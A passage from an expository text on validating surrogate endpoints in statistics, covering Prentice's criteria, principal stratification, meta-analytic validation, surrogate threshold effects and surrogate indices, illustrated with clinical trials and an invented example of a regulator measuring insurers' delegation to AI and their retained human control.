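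Researchers usually check the definition through the four criteria in the table below. *Prentice's Approach and the Meta-Analytic Paradigm* (Alonso, Molenberghs and colleagues, 2004) attributes only the last two to Prentice. Here f is a probability distribution, and the bar means "given".

| Criterion | In symbols | Among the insurers |
|---|---|---|
| The intervention affects the true endpoint | f(T ∣ Z) ≠ f(T) | 30% fail without the rule, 20% under it |
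| The intervention affects the surrogate | f(S ∣ Z) ≠ f(S) | 70% delegate heavily without the rule, 40% under it |
| The surrogate predicts the true endpoint | f(T ∣ S) ≠ f(T) | 35% of heavy delegators fail, 13% of light ones |
| Once S is known, Z makes no further difference to T | f(T ∣ S, Z) = f(T ∣ S) | Not met: a gap of 4 points remains at each level of delegation |

After six months the regulator could check only whether the rule had changed delegation. The other three criteria involve T, so the regulator would have to wait for the inspections to check them.

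The fourth criterion matters because of how the effect on T breaks down:

f(T | Z) = Σₛ f(T | S = s, Z) × f(S = s | Z).

If the criterion holds, the first factor doesn't depend on Z. If the rule also leaves delegation unchanged, the second factor doesn't depend on Z either, so the right side stays the same whatever the rule. Therefore, when the criterion holds, a rule that doesn't change delegation can't change control.

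A regulator would usually want to argue in the other direction, inferring a gain in control from a fall in delegation. *Does the Prentice criterion validate surrogate endpoints?* points out that, contrary to popular belief, the fourth criterion alone doesn't justify this. Buyse and Molenberghs (1998), in *Criteria for the Validation of Surrogate Endpoints in Randomized Experiments*, gave a counterexample with three levels of the surrogate, at which 20%, 50% and 80% of patients have the outcome. Without treatment, 50, 300 and 150 patients are at these levels. With treatment, the numbers are 150, 100 and 250. The treatment changes the surrogate a great deal, yet 56% of patients have the outcome in both groups. Prentice assumed that such exact cancellation doesn't occur, and expected this assumption to be harmless in most cases. It seems less harmless for delegation, where a rule might well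 make careful firms more careful and push careless ones into evading it.

### Why the fourth criterion is so demanding

Under the fourth criterion, the treatment may affect the outcome only through the surrogate. The insurers' rule has an obvious way around the surrogate, since people who can settle claims by hand can take over from a faulty AI even if they rarely look at its decisions.

Prentice's example shows how hard it can be to define a surrogate that meets the criterion. Counting deaths in trials of breast cancer screening takes years, so researchers hoped to count diagnoses of advanced cancer instead. To meet the criterion, screened and unscreened women without such a diagnosis must die of breast cancer at the same rate, so "advanced" has to include nearly every dangerous tumour. The two groups must also die at the same rate after a diagnosis of advanced cancer, so the category can't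 include tumours for which screening still improves survival. Widening the category makes the first requirement easier to meet but the second harder. The insurers' cut-off, at half of all claims, would face the same problem.

Prentice was "somewhat pessimistic" about the idea, and cited a large prevention trial that reduced smoking, blood pressure and cholesterol without the expected fall in deaths from heart disease. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)*, a set of reporting guidelines, calls Prentice's criteria conceptually important but of limited use in practice.

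Even when a surrogate meets the criterion, researchers can't easily confirm it. The criterion requires a difference of zero, and researchers can use a statistical test to find evidence against a zero difference but not to prove one. Among the insurers, the 4-point gap has a standard error (the typical size of its chance error) of about 2.8 points. The P value, the probability of a gap at least this large by chance alone, is about 0.15. The remaining effect is therefore not significant by the usual 5% standard, even though the example has a real one built into it.

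*Potential surrogate endpoints for overall survival in locoregionally advanced nasopharyngeal carcinoma* makes this mistake. It reports that treatment had no significant effect on five-year survival once the analysis separated patients by whether they had relapsed or died early, and it concludes from P values above 0.10 that the fourth criterion is satisfied.

Buyse and Molenberghs analysed a trial in which 190 patients with a degenerative eye disease took interferon or a placebo. The surrogate was losing at least two lines on a reading chart by six months, and the true endpoint was losing at least three lines by one year. Interferon made both more likely. After adjustment for the surrogate, interferon's remaining effect on the true endpoint had a P value of 0.34, so the surrogate seemed to pass. But a surrogate can pass this test just because the trial was small. With the same percentages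 in 1,900 patients, the test statistic would have been ten times as large and the P value about 0.002.

### The proportion of the effect explained

Freedman, Graubard and Schatzkin (1992), in *Statistical Validation of Intermediate Endpoints for Chronic Diseases*, suggested estimating how much of the effect the surrogate accounts for:

proportion explained = 1 − (adjusted effect / total effect).

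The insurers' rule reduces failures by 10 points in total and by 4 points among insurers with the same level of delegation. The proportion explained is 1 − 4/10, or 60%.

That figure is imprecise. With 1,000 insurers, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 34% to 130%. Freedman and colleagues found a similar problem in real data from 3,806 men who took the cholesterol drug cholestyramine or a placebo for an average of 7.4 years. They estimated that cholesterol explained half of the drug's effect on coronary heart disease, but the interval ran from 7% to 591%. The estimate divides one uncertain number by another, the total effect, so when the total effect might be close to zero, the result can be almost anything.

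Freedman and colleagues concluded that the total effect should be at least four times its standard error. At exactly four times, and in favourable conditions, a surrogate that truly explains the whole effect has a 92% chance of being shown to explain more than half of it, but only a 25% chance of being shown to explain more than three quarters. Buyse and Molenberghs object that nobody would need a surrogate if the effect on the true endpoint were known so precisely. This slightly overstates the problem, because one expensive trial could justify a surrogate for later, cheaper trials of similar treatments. Still, the calculation works best when the effect on the true endpoint is already known precisely, which is when a surrogate is least urgently needed.

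The proportion explained can also fall below 0 or above 100%. In the earlier example of a rule with a deadline for signatures, the rule added 4 errors per 1,000 decisions overall and 12 among firms with the same rate of sign-off. The proportion explained is 1 − 12/4, or −200%. If a rule instead reduced failures by 10 points overall but raised them by 2 among firms with the same delegation, the proportion would be 120%. A figure above 100% indicates that the rule causes harm by a route other than delegation, though it may look like a sign of an unusually good surrogate.

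Molenberghs, Buyse and colleagues (2002), in *Statistical challenges in the evaluation of surrogate endpoints in randomized trials*, calculated the proportion for five sets of trial data. The estimates ranged from −94% to 134%, and every interval extended beyond the range from 0 to 100%. They also found a problem that more data would not cure. When S and T are normally distributed,

proportion explained = (σₛₜ / σₛₛ) × (α / β),

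where α and β are the treatment's effects on S and T, σₛₜ is the covariance of S and T within a treatment group, and σₛₛ is the variance of S. If careless record-keeping adds enough random error to double that variance, the proportion explained falls by half, although the treatment works exactly as before. A delegation signal from patchy company logs could fail for this reason alone.

### Comparing insurers that would have behaved alike

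A deeper problem is that the adjusted effect compares different kinds of insurer. The lottery made the two groups of 500 alike at the start, but it did not make the 300 light delegators under the rule resemble the 150 without it. Those 150 had people look at most claims even though nobody required it. The 300 include similar insurers, but also others that delegated lightly only because of the rule and may have weaker staff or worse software. Adjusting for something measured after the intervention has therefore brought back the confounding that the lottery removed. Shafie Khorassani and colleagues note that, for related reasons, Prentice's regression doesn't support causal claims about a surrogate.

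In 2002, Constantine Frangakis and Donald Rubin proposed a way around this called *principal stratification*. Each insurer has two potential values of the surrogate, S(0) without the rule and S(1) under it. Frangakis and Rubin group insurers by this pair and compare outcomes only among insurers with the same pair. The pair doesn't depend on the lottery, so, as *Hard, harder, hardest* explains, the pair works like a characteristic that each insurer had from the start, and the comparison remains randomised.

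*Informed decision‐making* (Weir and Taylor, 2022) describes the main requirement, *causal necessity*, under which the treatment can affect the outcome T only in units where it also affects the surrogate S. In symbols, T(0) and T(1) must have the same distribution among units with S(0) = S(1) = s, for every s. Frangakis and Rubin also required the surrogate to predict T well in later studies that record only S.

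To apply this to the insurers, assume that the rule never causes an insurer to delegate more. Then 40% delegate heavily with or without the rule, 30% delegate lightly either way, and 30% switch from heavy to light because of the rule. The table shows three possible sets of failure rates, without the rule and under it.

| Kind of insurer | Rule works only by reducing delegation | Rule helps all insurers equally | Switchers resemble the insurers around them |
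|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy either way (40%) | 32% → 32% | 42% → 32% | 36% → 32% |
| Switches to light (30%) | 41.3% → 8% | 28% → 18% | 36% → 12% |
| Light either way (30%) | 16% → 16% | 16% → 6% | 16% → 12% |

All three columns reproduce every figure in the trial, so a larger trial would not show which is correct. If the rule works only by reducing delegation, the signal is a perfect surrogate in Frangakis and Rubin's sense and explains 100% of the effect. If the rule helps all insurers equally, including those whose delegation stays the same, the signal explains none of the effect. The 60% figure is correct only if switchers fail as often as other heavy delegators without the rule, and as often as other light delegators under it.

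The regulator can observe only one of S(0) and S(1) for each insurer and has to infer the other. Random assignment and the assumption that no insurer delegates more under the rule are enough to estimate the size of each group, but not the failure rates within it. Estimating those rates takes further assumptions, such as a model of how the two potential values relate to the risk of failure. The method also assumes that one insurer's results don't depend on which others were assigned the rule. That would be false if insurers under the rule hired the best claims staff away from the rest.

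### When delegation is measured again and again

A regulator would probably measure delegation every month or quarter. Prentice allowed S to be a whole history of measurements. That history matters because two insurers with the same level of delegation today may differ greatly. One that has delegated heavily for five years may have nobody left who remembers how to settle a claim.

dos Santos and Parast (2026), in *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Jointly Longitudinal Outcomes and Surrogate Markers*, extend the proportion explained to studies that measure both S and T repeatedly. At each time t they take the total effect Δ(t) and a residual effect Δ_R(t), which compares treated and untreated outcomes among units whose surrogate would have had the same history up to t either way. The cumulative proportion explained is

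1 − [Δ_R(0) + … + Δ_R(t)] / [Δ(0) + … + Δ(t)].

Suppose a rule reduces failures by 2 points at the first inspection, none of it through delegation, and by 8 points at the second, with a residual effect of 2 points. Delegation explains 0% of the effect at the first inspection and 75% at the second. The cumulative figure is 1 − 4/10, again 60%, because the larger effect at the second inspection gets more weight. A regulator who saw only the 60% would not know that the signal was useless at the first inspection, when an early signal is supposed to help.

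dos Santos and Parast tested haemoglobin A1c as a surrogate for albumin in the urine, a sign of kidney damage, in a trial of intensive treatment for 1,441 people with type 1 diabetes. With up to seven years of past A1c values, the cumulative proportion explained was 87%, with a 90% interval from 61% to 128%. They wanted the lower end to exceed 75%, so they concluded that the evidence was insufficient. Regulators already accept A1c for complications of this kind, and albumin is itself a laboratory measure, presumably easier to predict than how patients feel or how long they live. If A1c can't pass in a trial of this size, a new delegation signal is unlikely to do better in a few hundred firms.

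The result changed substantially when they used only the current A1c value. They show that, under certain conditions, leaving out older values makes the proportion explained too low, which at least makes researchers less likely to accept a bad surrogate. But they also rely on the assumption behind the last column of the insurers' table, now applied to entire histories, and acknowledge that the available data can't test such assumptions.

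Dos Santos and Parast's method also requires a treatment that researchers assign at random once and never change. But regulators revise rules and firms change how they comply, and dos Santos and Parast say the definition would need careful reformulation for treatments that vary over time. The method allows only weak dependence between units. If 300 insurers buy their AI from one supplier, a single update could change delegation in all of them on the same day. The regulator could treat each supplier's customers as one unit, but might then have a dozen units instead of a thousand.

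Some insurers will also close or merge before the second inspection and so have no value of T. *Characterizing Survivor Principal Strata Over Time* (2026) addresses the same problem in medicine, where a patient's ability to function is undefined after death. It groups patients by whether they would survive under each treatment. Without a correction of this kind, a costly rule that bankrupted the weakest insurers would appear to have improved control among the rest.

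Regulators also rarely assign rules at random. *Assessing surrogate heterogeneity in real world data using meta-learners* develops a way to evaluate surrogates when treatment was not randomised, using characteristics recorded before treatment. For the insurers, those records would have to include how experienced the claims staff were.

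## Testing a surrogate across many studies

The insurers' trial gives a regulator one effect on delegation and one effect on control. The rule cut heavy delegation by 30 points and failures by 10. The trial does not show whether a different rule would cut both in the same proportion, and a regulator can find out only by trying more rules. Predicting that a rule which cuts heavy delegation by 15 points will cut failures by 5 assumes a straight line through zero and a single data point.

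*The validation of surrogate endpoints in meta-analyses of randomized experiments* (Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues, 2000) turned this idea into what is now the standard method. The method is a meta-analysis, meaning that it pools many trials. It uses the differences between trials as its data, whereas most meta-analyses estimate how well a treatment works, and those differences are a nuisance.

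### One point per trial

The method has two stages. Within each trial *i*, researchers fit

S = aᵢ + αᵢZ + e and T = bᵢ + βᵢZ + u,

where Z marks treatment as before, and αᵢ and βᵢ are the treatment's effects on the surrogate and the true endpoint in that trial. The terms e and u hold whatever is peculiar to each patient.

Researchers then plot one point per trial, with αᵢ along the bottom and βᵢ up the side, and fit a line:

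βᵢ = λ₀ + λ₁αᵢ + error.

The *trial-level R²* is the share of the variation in βᵢ that the line accounts for. At 1, every trial lies on the line, and at 0, knowing a treatment's effect on the surrogate does not help predict its effect on the outcome. The full version also uses the average level of the surrogate among untreated patients in each trial. The *individual-level R²* is the squared correlation between e and u. It measures whether, among patients in the same trial on the same treatment, those who do better on the surrogate also do better on the outcome. Buyse and colleagues call a surrogate valid only if both figures are "sufficiently close to one", but do not specify how close.

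Unlike Prentice's criteria, this method doesn't require a significant effect on the true endpoint. Failed treatments are as informative as successful ones, provided their effects vary.

Buyse and colleagues tested the method on four trials of chemotherapy for advanced ovarian cancer, with 1,194 patients. The surrogate was the time until the cancer progressed, and the true endpoint was survival. Four trials are too few to fit a line, so they split the two larger trials by hospital, which gave 50 units. The trial-level R² was 0.94 and the individual-level R² was 0.89. For one of the smaller trials, the line from the larger ones predicted an effect on survival of 0.17 on a logarithmic scale, and the observed effect was 0.14. For the other, the predicted effect was 0.10 and the observed effect was 0.03.

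They concluded that time to progression could replace survival, but the gain was modest because most patients died within a year of progressing. A surrogate that occurs shortly before the outcome is easier to validate but saves less time. All 50 units compared the same two drug combinations, so the high R² shows that the relationship held from hospital to hospital but is little evidence that it would hold for a different drug.

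### How much one trial can matter

Burzykowski's *Meta-analysis and validation of surrogate endpoints* gives treatment effects from ten trials in advanced colorectal cancer. Each effect is the negative logarithm of a hazard ratio, so positive numbers mean benefit. In one trial of 422 patients, the effect was 0.43 on progression-free survival (the time until a patient's cancer progresses or the patient dies) and 0.24 on overall survival. A line fitted to the ten pairs of effects has a slope of 0.82 and an R² of 0.93. Correcting for the error in each estimate raises R² to 0.98.

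One trial, with 148 patients, had effects of 1.39 and 1.19, while no effect in the other nine trials exceeded 0.43. Refitting the line without it lowers the uncorrected R² from 0.93 to about 0.55. Some of that drop reflects noise in the remaining estimates, which a correction would partly remove, but the seemingly near-perfect relationship depends heavily on this one small trial.

A later meta-analysis of 22 trials and 16,762 patients found an R² of only 0.46, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 0.68. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* links the fall to more effective drugs for patients whose cancer has already progressed, because these drugs change survival after the surrogate has been recorded. That is plausible, but the first estimate was probably always less certain than its reported interval of 0.88 to 1.00 suggested.

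### Strong among patients, weak among treatments

The association between a signal and an outcome can be strong at one level and weak at the other, as in this invented example. Suppose four trials each test a different rule for insurers. The signal is the percentage of claims that nobody reviews, and the outcome is the number of hours an insurer takes to reverse a batch of its AI's decisions. In every group of insurers, a rise of ten percentage points in unreviewed claims is associated with five more hours, and insurers follow this pattern so closely that the individual-level R² is 0.90.

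| Rule | Cut in unreviewed claims (points) | Hours saved if the pattern among insurers held | Hours actually saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 5 | 8 |
| B | 20 | 10 | 4 |
| C | 30 | 15 | 4 |
| D | 40 | 20 | 7 |

The trial-level R² is 0.04. Rule D cuts unreviewed claims four times as much as rule A but saves less time. Insurers that review many claims may be quick mainly because they have experienced staff, which rules B, C and D don't provide. Rule A may save more time because it also makes insurers rehearse a reversal.

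Some breast cancer patients receive drugs before surgery, and some of them have no invasive cancer left when the surgeon operates, which is called a pathological complete response. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* describes an analysis by Cortazar and colleagues that pooled 12 trials with 11,955 patients. Patients with a complete response had less than half the hazard of a relapse or other serious event (hazard ratio 0.44). But the trial-level R² was 0.03, with an interval from 0 to 0.25, so treatments that produced more complete responses did not reliably prevent more of these events.

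Critics replied that the analysis included only 12 trials, that the treatments differed greatly, and that it mixed molecular types of cancer. These are fair reasons to doubt that 0.03 is definitive. Some critics also argued that complete response should count as a surrogate because of the association among patients, but that association isn't enough, as rule D illustrates.

In the same disease, *disease-free survival* is a much better surrogate. After surgery for early HER2-positive breast cancer, it is the time until the cancer returns or the patient dies. Across eight trials of HER2-targeted drugs, with 21,480 patients, its patient-level correlation with overall survival was 0.90 and its trial-level R² was 0.85 (interval 0.67 to 1.00), although this analysis left out one outlying trial. It takes about 6 years for a fifth of these patients to relapse or die and about 13 years for a fifth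 to die, so the surrogate could halve the length of a trial. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* also lists metastasis-free survival in localised prostate cancer as a success. But in most advanced solid tumours, tumour response and progression-free survival have failed as surrogates.

Conversely, Alonso and colleagues point out that a surrogate can be poor for individuals and still promising across trials. Patchy company logs might make the signal nearly useless for judging one firm, but random recording errors largely cancel in an average over 500 firms. Buyse and colleagues thought a surrogate with a low individual-level R² was unlikely to be good even if its trial-level R² were 1. For someone choosing among rules, Alonso and colleagues have the better argument, because the choice depends on the rules' average effects.

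### When noise looks like agreement

Each point on the graph is an estimate, and its two errors are related, because both effects come from the same patients. If the treated group happens to contain healthier people, both effects will look too good. Let R be the true correlation between effects across trials and ρ the correlation between the errors. Let κ be the variance of the errors divided by the variance of the true effects, and suppose it is the same for surrogate and outcome. The correlation that a naive analysis finds is then

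(R + κρ) / (1 + κ).

Suppose the true correlation between rules' effects on delegation and their effects on control is 0.2, so the true R² is 0.04. If ρ is 0.9 and κ is 9, the naive correlation is (0.2 + 8.1)/10 = 0.83, which gives an R² of 0.69. A set of small, noisy trials would then make a very weak signal look fairly strong.

Burzykowski warns that this can happen even in large trials if the outcome is rare, as loss of control presumably is at first. Good practice is therefore to model the errors in both effects together. A task force of ISPOR, a professional society for health economics, recommended this in its 2026 report, *Methods for Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints for Health Technology Assessment Decision Making* (Bujkiewicz, Ciani and colleagues). The report calls simple unweighted regression unsuitable.

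The choice of units can matter just as much. *The Meta-analytic Framework for the Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (Molenberghs, Burzykowski and colleagues, 2008) used five trials of schizophrenia drugs to test whether a 30-item symptom scale could replace the doctor's overall impression of how a patient had changed. One version of the analysis gave an R² of 0.96 when the units were the five trials, but 0.59 when they were the 176 doctors and other investigators who treated the patients. That version uses two numbers to predict the treatment effect on the doctor's impression in each unit, so with only five units, pure noise would produce an average R² of 0.5. Molenberghs and colleagues rightly distrusted the higher figure. The lower figure has a weakness too, because some investigators treated only two patients.

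### The surrogate threshold effect

R² measures how well the points fit a line. A regulator with a new rule also needs to know how large an effect on the signal is enough. Burzykowski and Buyse (2006) proposed the *surrogate threshold effect* for this purpose. It is the smallest effect on the surrogate that predicts a non-zero effect on the true endpoint, after accounting for the prediction's uncertainty.

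Suppose earlier trials give the line

predicted outcome effect = 0.7 × surrogate effect − 0.05,

with a 95% prediction margin of 0.196 on either side. These numbers are invented, and the effects are on the same scale as in the colorectal trials. A surrogate effect of 0.20 predicts an outcome effect of 0.09, but the interval runs from −0.106 to 0.286, so the treatment might do harm. The threshold is where the lower end of the interval reaches zero:

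0.7 × surrogate effect − 0.05 − 0.196 = 0, so surrogate effect = 0.246/0.7 ≈ 0.35.

On this scale, 0.35 means that a treatment must cut the hazard of progression by about 30% before anyone can be confident that it prolongs life at all. Only two of the ten colorectal trials had an effect that large. Molenberghs and colleagues advise looking for a threshold well within the range of effects seen in earlier trials, and preferably close to the average effect.

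They divide the variance of a prediction into three parts:

error in the new trial + error in the earlier trials + (1 − R²) × variance of the true outcome effects.

Enrolling more patients reduces the first two parts but not the third, which could account for the whole margin in the example. If true outcome effects vary between trials with a standard deviation of 0.2, and the trial-level R² is 0.75, that part alone gives a margin of 1.96 × 0.2 × √0.25 = 0.196. The margin would be wider with a limited number of earlier trials, especially for a treatment whose effect on the surrogate was unlike any seen before.

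A high R² does not guarantee a useful threshold. If every trial lay exactly on the line true effect = 0.7 × surrogate effect − 0.35, R² would be 1, but a treatment would need a surrogate effect of more than 0.5 to have any benefit on the true outcome.

### Where numerical cut-offs come from

In 2010 the committee that decides which treatments German public health insurance covers asked IQWiG, the country's institute for assessing medical benefit, how to validate surrogates in cancer. IQWiG's *Validity of surrogate endpoints in oncology* (2011) found no generally accepted threshold in the literature, though various authors had suggested a correlation of 0.9. It proposed a scheme for discussion. Under this scheme, a highly reliable validation study proves a surrogate valid if the correlation between effects has a lower confidence limit of at least 0.85, and invalid if the correlation is 0.7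 or less. These thresholds are therefore conventions rather than calculated points at which decisions start to go wrong.

Other researchers use different thresholds. Belin, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *Progression-free survival as a surrogate for overall survival in oncology trials*, reviewed 91 validation studies and used a trial-level R² of 0.6 as their main threshold. Some of the difference is only in scale, because IQWiG's figures are correlations (R) and must be squared to compare them with R².

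| Cut-off | As R | As R² |
|---|---|---|
| Suggested by various authors whom IQWiG cites | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| IQWiG, valid (applies to the lower confidence limit) | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Belin and colleagues, valid | 0.77 | 0.60 |
| IQWiG, invalid | 0.70 | 0.49 |

A figure of 0.7 therefore fails IQWiG's scheme if it is a correlation, but comes close to the upper cut-off if it is an R². The confidence limit also matters. Disease-free survival in HER2-positive breast cancer has an R² of 0.85, well above the cut-off in all but the strictest convention. But its lower limit of 0.67 corresponds to a correlation of 0.82, so IQWiG's rule would still class one of the better-supported surrogates in cancer as unclear.

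In unclear cases, IQWiG uses the surrogate threshold effect. The 95% confidence interval for the new treatment's effect on the surrogate must lie entirely above this threshold. For a weaker grade of conclusion, only the 80% interval must. If the threshold is 0.35 and the new effect has a standard error of 0.1, the estimate must exceed about 0.55 for the stronger grade and 0.48 for the weaker.

Few validation studies could meet these standards. Buch and Schönstein (2025), in *Evaluation of surrogate validation approaches accepted in German health technology assessment*, simulated five trials of 1,000 patients each, with a treatment that cut the hazards of both progression and death by 30%. The threshold approach reached the stronger grade only about 40% of the time, or 60% with a less cautious calculation. That rate exceeded 80% only when treatments halved both hazards. The correlation approach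 did worse in every scenario, unsurprisingly, because they set the true correlation at 0.85, which only just meets the required minimum, so the lower confidence limit will seldom meet it.

Both work for the drug company Boehringer Ingelheim, which would benefit from looser standards. One alternative they mention is using the line itself instead of the lower prediction limit. In the worked example, that would lower the threshold from 0.35 to 0.07, and a treatment just above it would be almost as likely to harm patients as to help them. Their simulation is better evidence that five trials are too few than that the standard is too high.

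According to Bujkiewicz and colleagues, IQWiG is still the only agency of its kind that sets a numerical minimum. Technical guidance for NICE, its counterpart in England, suggests that a cut-off may be unnecessary and that assessors should look at the predicted effect and its uncertainty. This approach seems better for delegation, because whether an R² of 0.6 is good enough depends on how much harm a wrong prediction would do. A mistake about a reversible reporting rule would be much less harmful than a mistake about permanently losing control.

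But without a cut-off, researchers can more easily reach the conclusion they hope for. Belin and colleagues reviewed 91 studies, 47 of which concluded that progression-free survival was a good surrogate for overall survival. In 15 of those 47, the reported results gave no quantitative support for that conclusion.

### Can statistics settle the matter?

Alonso and colleagues, who helped develop these methods, argue that statistical evidence alone can never validate a surrogate, and that researchers must also weigh clinical and biological evidence. The main reason is that the line may not hold for a new kind of treatment, a problem Fleming calls bridging. Buyse and colleagues call applying the line to such a treatment a "leap of faith", which rests primarily on biology.

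A good fit also does not establish causation. In 2000 Buyse and colleagues suggested that a high individual-level R² makes a causal link likely. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis*, which Buyse also led, is more cautious, because confounding alone can produce a high individual-level R². It adds that even a high trial-level R² does not prove that the surrogate lies on the causal path.

A biological rationale needs checking just as much, as the drugs that suppressed extra heartbeats showed. Bujkiewicz and colleagues treat a plausible mechanism as usually necessary but never sufficient, and they say robust data showing no relationship overturn the rationale, however sensible it seemed. Statistics can therefore provide stronger grounds for rejecting a surrogate than for accepting one. A trial-level R² near zero, precisely estimated across many varied rules, would be a strong reason to stop using a delegation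 signal to choose between rules like those. Even with an R² of 0.9, it would still be unclear why the signal worked and whether the next rule would work in the same way.

The method needs many trials, which Alonso and colleagues defend as "a necessary requirement in preparation of a potentially serious decision".

### What the method would require of delegation research

Researchers would need to study many rules or changes of practice, each with a comparison group, and measure how each one affects both delegation and control. Ten would probably not be enough. When Buyse and colleagues simulated trials whose effects varied little, their software could fit the full model in 98% of runs with 50 trials but in only 44% with ten.

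The rules would have to differ in how much they change delegation. If 50 rules had the same effect, every point would fall in the same place and researchers could not estimate the slope. Splitting one large trial by region, as Buyse and colleagues split theirs by hospital, would produce more points, but all for the same rule. Researchers would also have to include the rules that achieved nothing, which regulators may be reluctant to publicise.

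The studies would also have to measure the same things in the same way. In the trial of interferon for eye disease, Buyse and colleagues treated the change in patients' eyesight as a number and found a trial-level R² of 0.69. Alonso and colleagues reduced the same measurements to whether a patient had lost a set number of lines on the eye chart, and found 0.38. If one regulator records the percentage of claims that an AI settles alone and another records only whether it exceeds 50%, their results may not belong on the same graph. A study that measures only the fall in delegation adds no point to the graph, however large and careful it is.

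## Surrogates for long-term social and economic outcomes

A job-training programme may take a decade to show its full effect on employment, but its funders have to decide whether to continue it long before then. In *The Surrogate Index*, Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025) estimate such long-term effects by combining experiments that measure only short-term effects with past data on other people. These data include the same short-term measures and the long-term outcome, but they needn't show who received any treatment.

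### How the index works

The *surrogate index* is the average long-term outcome, in the past data, among people with given short-term results S and given characteristics X before treatment:

μ(s, x) = E[T | S = s, X = x].

S can be a list of measures. Researchers estimate μ from the past data, use it to predict T for everyone in the new experiment, and compare the average predictions for treated and untreated people.

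Suppose the regulator in the insurers' trial has the six-month figures on delegation but can't wait two years for the inspections. In an older study of other insurers, also invented, 34.5% of heavy delegators and 13.3% of light delegators failed to carry out such instructions. The regulator uses these rates as an index, assigning each insurer in the trial the risk that matches its level of delegation. The rule cut the share of heavy delegators from 70% to 40%, so the average predicted risk is 28.2% without the rule and 21.8% under it, a fall of 6.4 points. The inspections later find a fall of 10 points. The index underestimates the fall by 3.6 points because insurers under the rule fail less often than others with the same level of delegation.

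The method relies on three assumptions:

- *No unmeasured confounding of the treatment.* Nothing unmeasured affects both who receives the treatment and how they fare. Random assignment ensures this.
- *Surrogacy.* This is Prentice's fourth criterion, that the treatment makes no further difference once the surrogate is known, applied to all the short-term measures together.
- *Comparability.* People with the same S and X have the same distribution of outcomes in the past data as in the experiment.

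Athey and colleagues prove that these assumptions have no testable implications when no dataset contains both the treatment and the long-term outcome. The regulator therefore can't detect the missing 3.6 points before the inspections. *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?* (2026) says that treatment effects that bypass the surrogate are common in practice.

### The case for several signals

A set of measures is a more plausible surrogate than any one of them alone. In an example from Athey and colleagues, education raises wages by improving mathematical, language and social skills, so a mathematics test alone misses the effects through language and social skills. Using several measures also gives some protection against a treatment that artificially improves one of them. For example, if past adverts were informative, people who clicked on them often went on to buy. Clickbait attracts clicks from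 people with no interest in the product, but a researcher who also records how long they stay on the website is more likely to notice.

In the simplest version, researchers multiply the treatment's effect on each measure by that measure's weight in the past data and add up the results. Suppose the regulator also tests how many of each insurer's claims staff can settle a claim by hand. The rule cuts heavy delegation by 30 points and raises this share by 20 points. In the past data, a one-point improvement in either goes with 0.2 points fewer failures, so the predicted fall is

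(30 × 0.2) + (20 × 0.2) = 6 + 4 = 10 points.

The staff test has covered the route that delegation missed.

Adding more signals doesn't guarantee a valid surrogate. Margueritte, Krijthe and colleagues (2026), in *Learning plug-in surrogate endpoints for randomized experiments*, warn that regressing an outcome on many measures can produce a misleading composite if the measures and the outcome share a cause. Each added measure may also have its own confounders. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) proposes using other variables as stand-ins for the unmeasured causes, which helps only if such variables exist.

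### The job-training test

GAIN was a Californian programme of the 1980s that helped welfare recipients find work. In Riverside, the research organisation MDRC randomly assigned 5,445 people to the programme or a control group. Over the next nine years, the programme raised the average quarterly employment rate by 6.4 percentage points.

Athey and colleagues set aside the long-term results for Riverside and tried to estimate them from the early quarters. They fitted their surrogate index to 13,725 people in Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego, using employment, earnings and welfare receipt in each quarter.

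| Quarters of data used | Average effect on employment so far (points) | Nine-year effect predicted by the index (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |

After six quarters, the effect measured up to that point was nearly double the nine-year effect, because the benefit later faded. The index missed the nine-year effect by only 0.3 points. It did about as well for earnings, predicting a gain of $239 a quarter when the actual gain was $249.

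This is an impressive result, but the test was easier than a real application. The nine-year average includes the first six quarters, so a sixth of the outcome was already known. Athey and colleagues also needed the nine-year data to find out that six quarters were enough. Someone who had used only the first three quarters would have predicted an effect a third too small.

The full data made it possible to test the assumptions directly. Given six quarters of measures, the programme made little further difference to employment (0.4 points, with a standard error of 0.8), as surrogacy requires. Comparability failed, because people in Riverside had a long-term employment rate 1.1 points lower than similar people elsewhere, about three times the standard error. A constant gap does not bias the estimated effect, because it cancels when researchers subtract one group's average from the other's,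 but nobody with only the early data could know that the gap was constant. The estimated range for the effect was −18.6 to 12.4 points without the surrogacy assumption and −7.6 to 19.4 points without comparability, so most of the precision came from the assumptions.

Athey and colleagues hope that researchers will build a public library of indices that have matched long-term results. *Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints Based on Meta-Analysis with Surrogate Indices* (2025) points out that an index that predicts accurately in one experiment may not do so in others. It proposes judging an index across many trials, as medical statisticians judge a single surrogate.

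### Nine trials in development economics

Bernard, Lee and Wang (2023), in *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data*, ran a broader test on nine randomised trials of programmes such as cash grants, deworming and psychotherapy, with outcomes measured 5 to 20 years after treatment. In each trial they fitted a surrogate index to the control group, used it to predict the long-term outcomes of both groups, and compared the predicted treatment effect with the measured one.

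The index underestimated effects by about 0.05 standard deviations on average, nearly half the average real effect of 0.105. Combining measures helped little. The bias was −0.059 with the single most predictive measure and −0.049 with a regression on all of them, a small difference given the uncertainty in both figures.

Bernard and colleagues suggest two causes. The first is missing surrogates. If deworming raised adult income through both schooling and social skills, researchers who measured only schooling would miss part of the benefit. The second is that the predictions bunch around the average, so someone with an exceptionally good outcome typically has a prediction only slightly above the mean. This explanation is less convincing by itself, because predictions from any imperfect regression bunch in this way, and the group averages would still be correct if surrogacy held. Bunching becomes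 a problem when noisy measures, or a fitting method that deliberately shrinks the weights, make the weights too small.

Indices that predicted individual outcomes more accurately were not noticeably less biased, presumably because an index can predict well from variables the treatment doesn't change.

Treating the index as a reasonable lower bound on the benefit, as Bernard and colleagues suggest, is risky for any single estimate. The biases had a standard deviation of about 0.09, so if they follow a bell curve, nearly three in ten estimates would be too high. The estimated effects also tended to shrink towards zero, so a harmful change, such as a practice that erodes human control, would look milder than it is.

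### Online experiments

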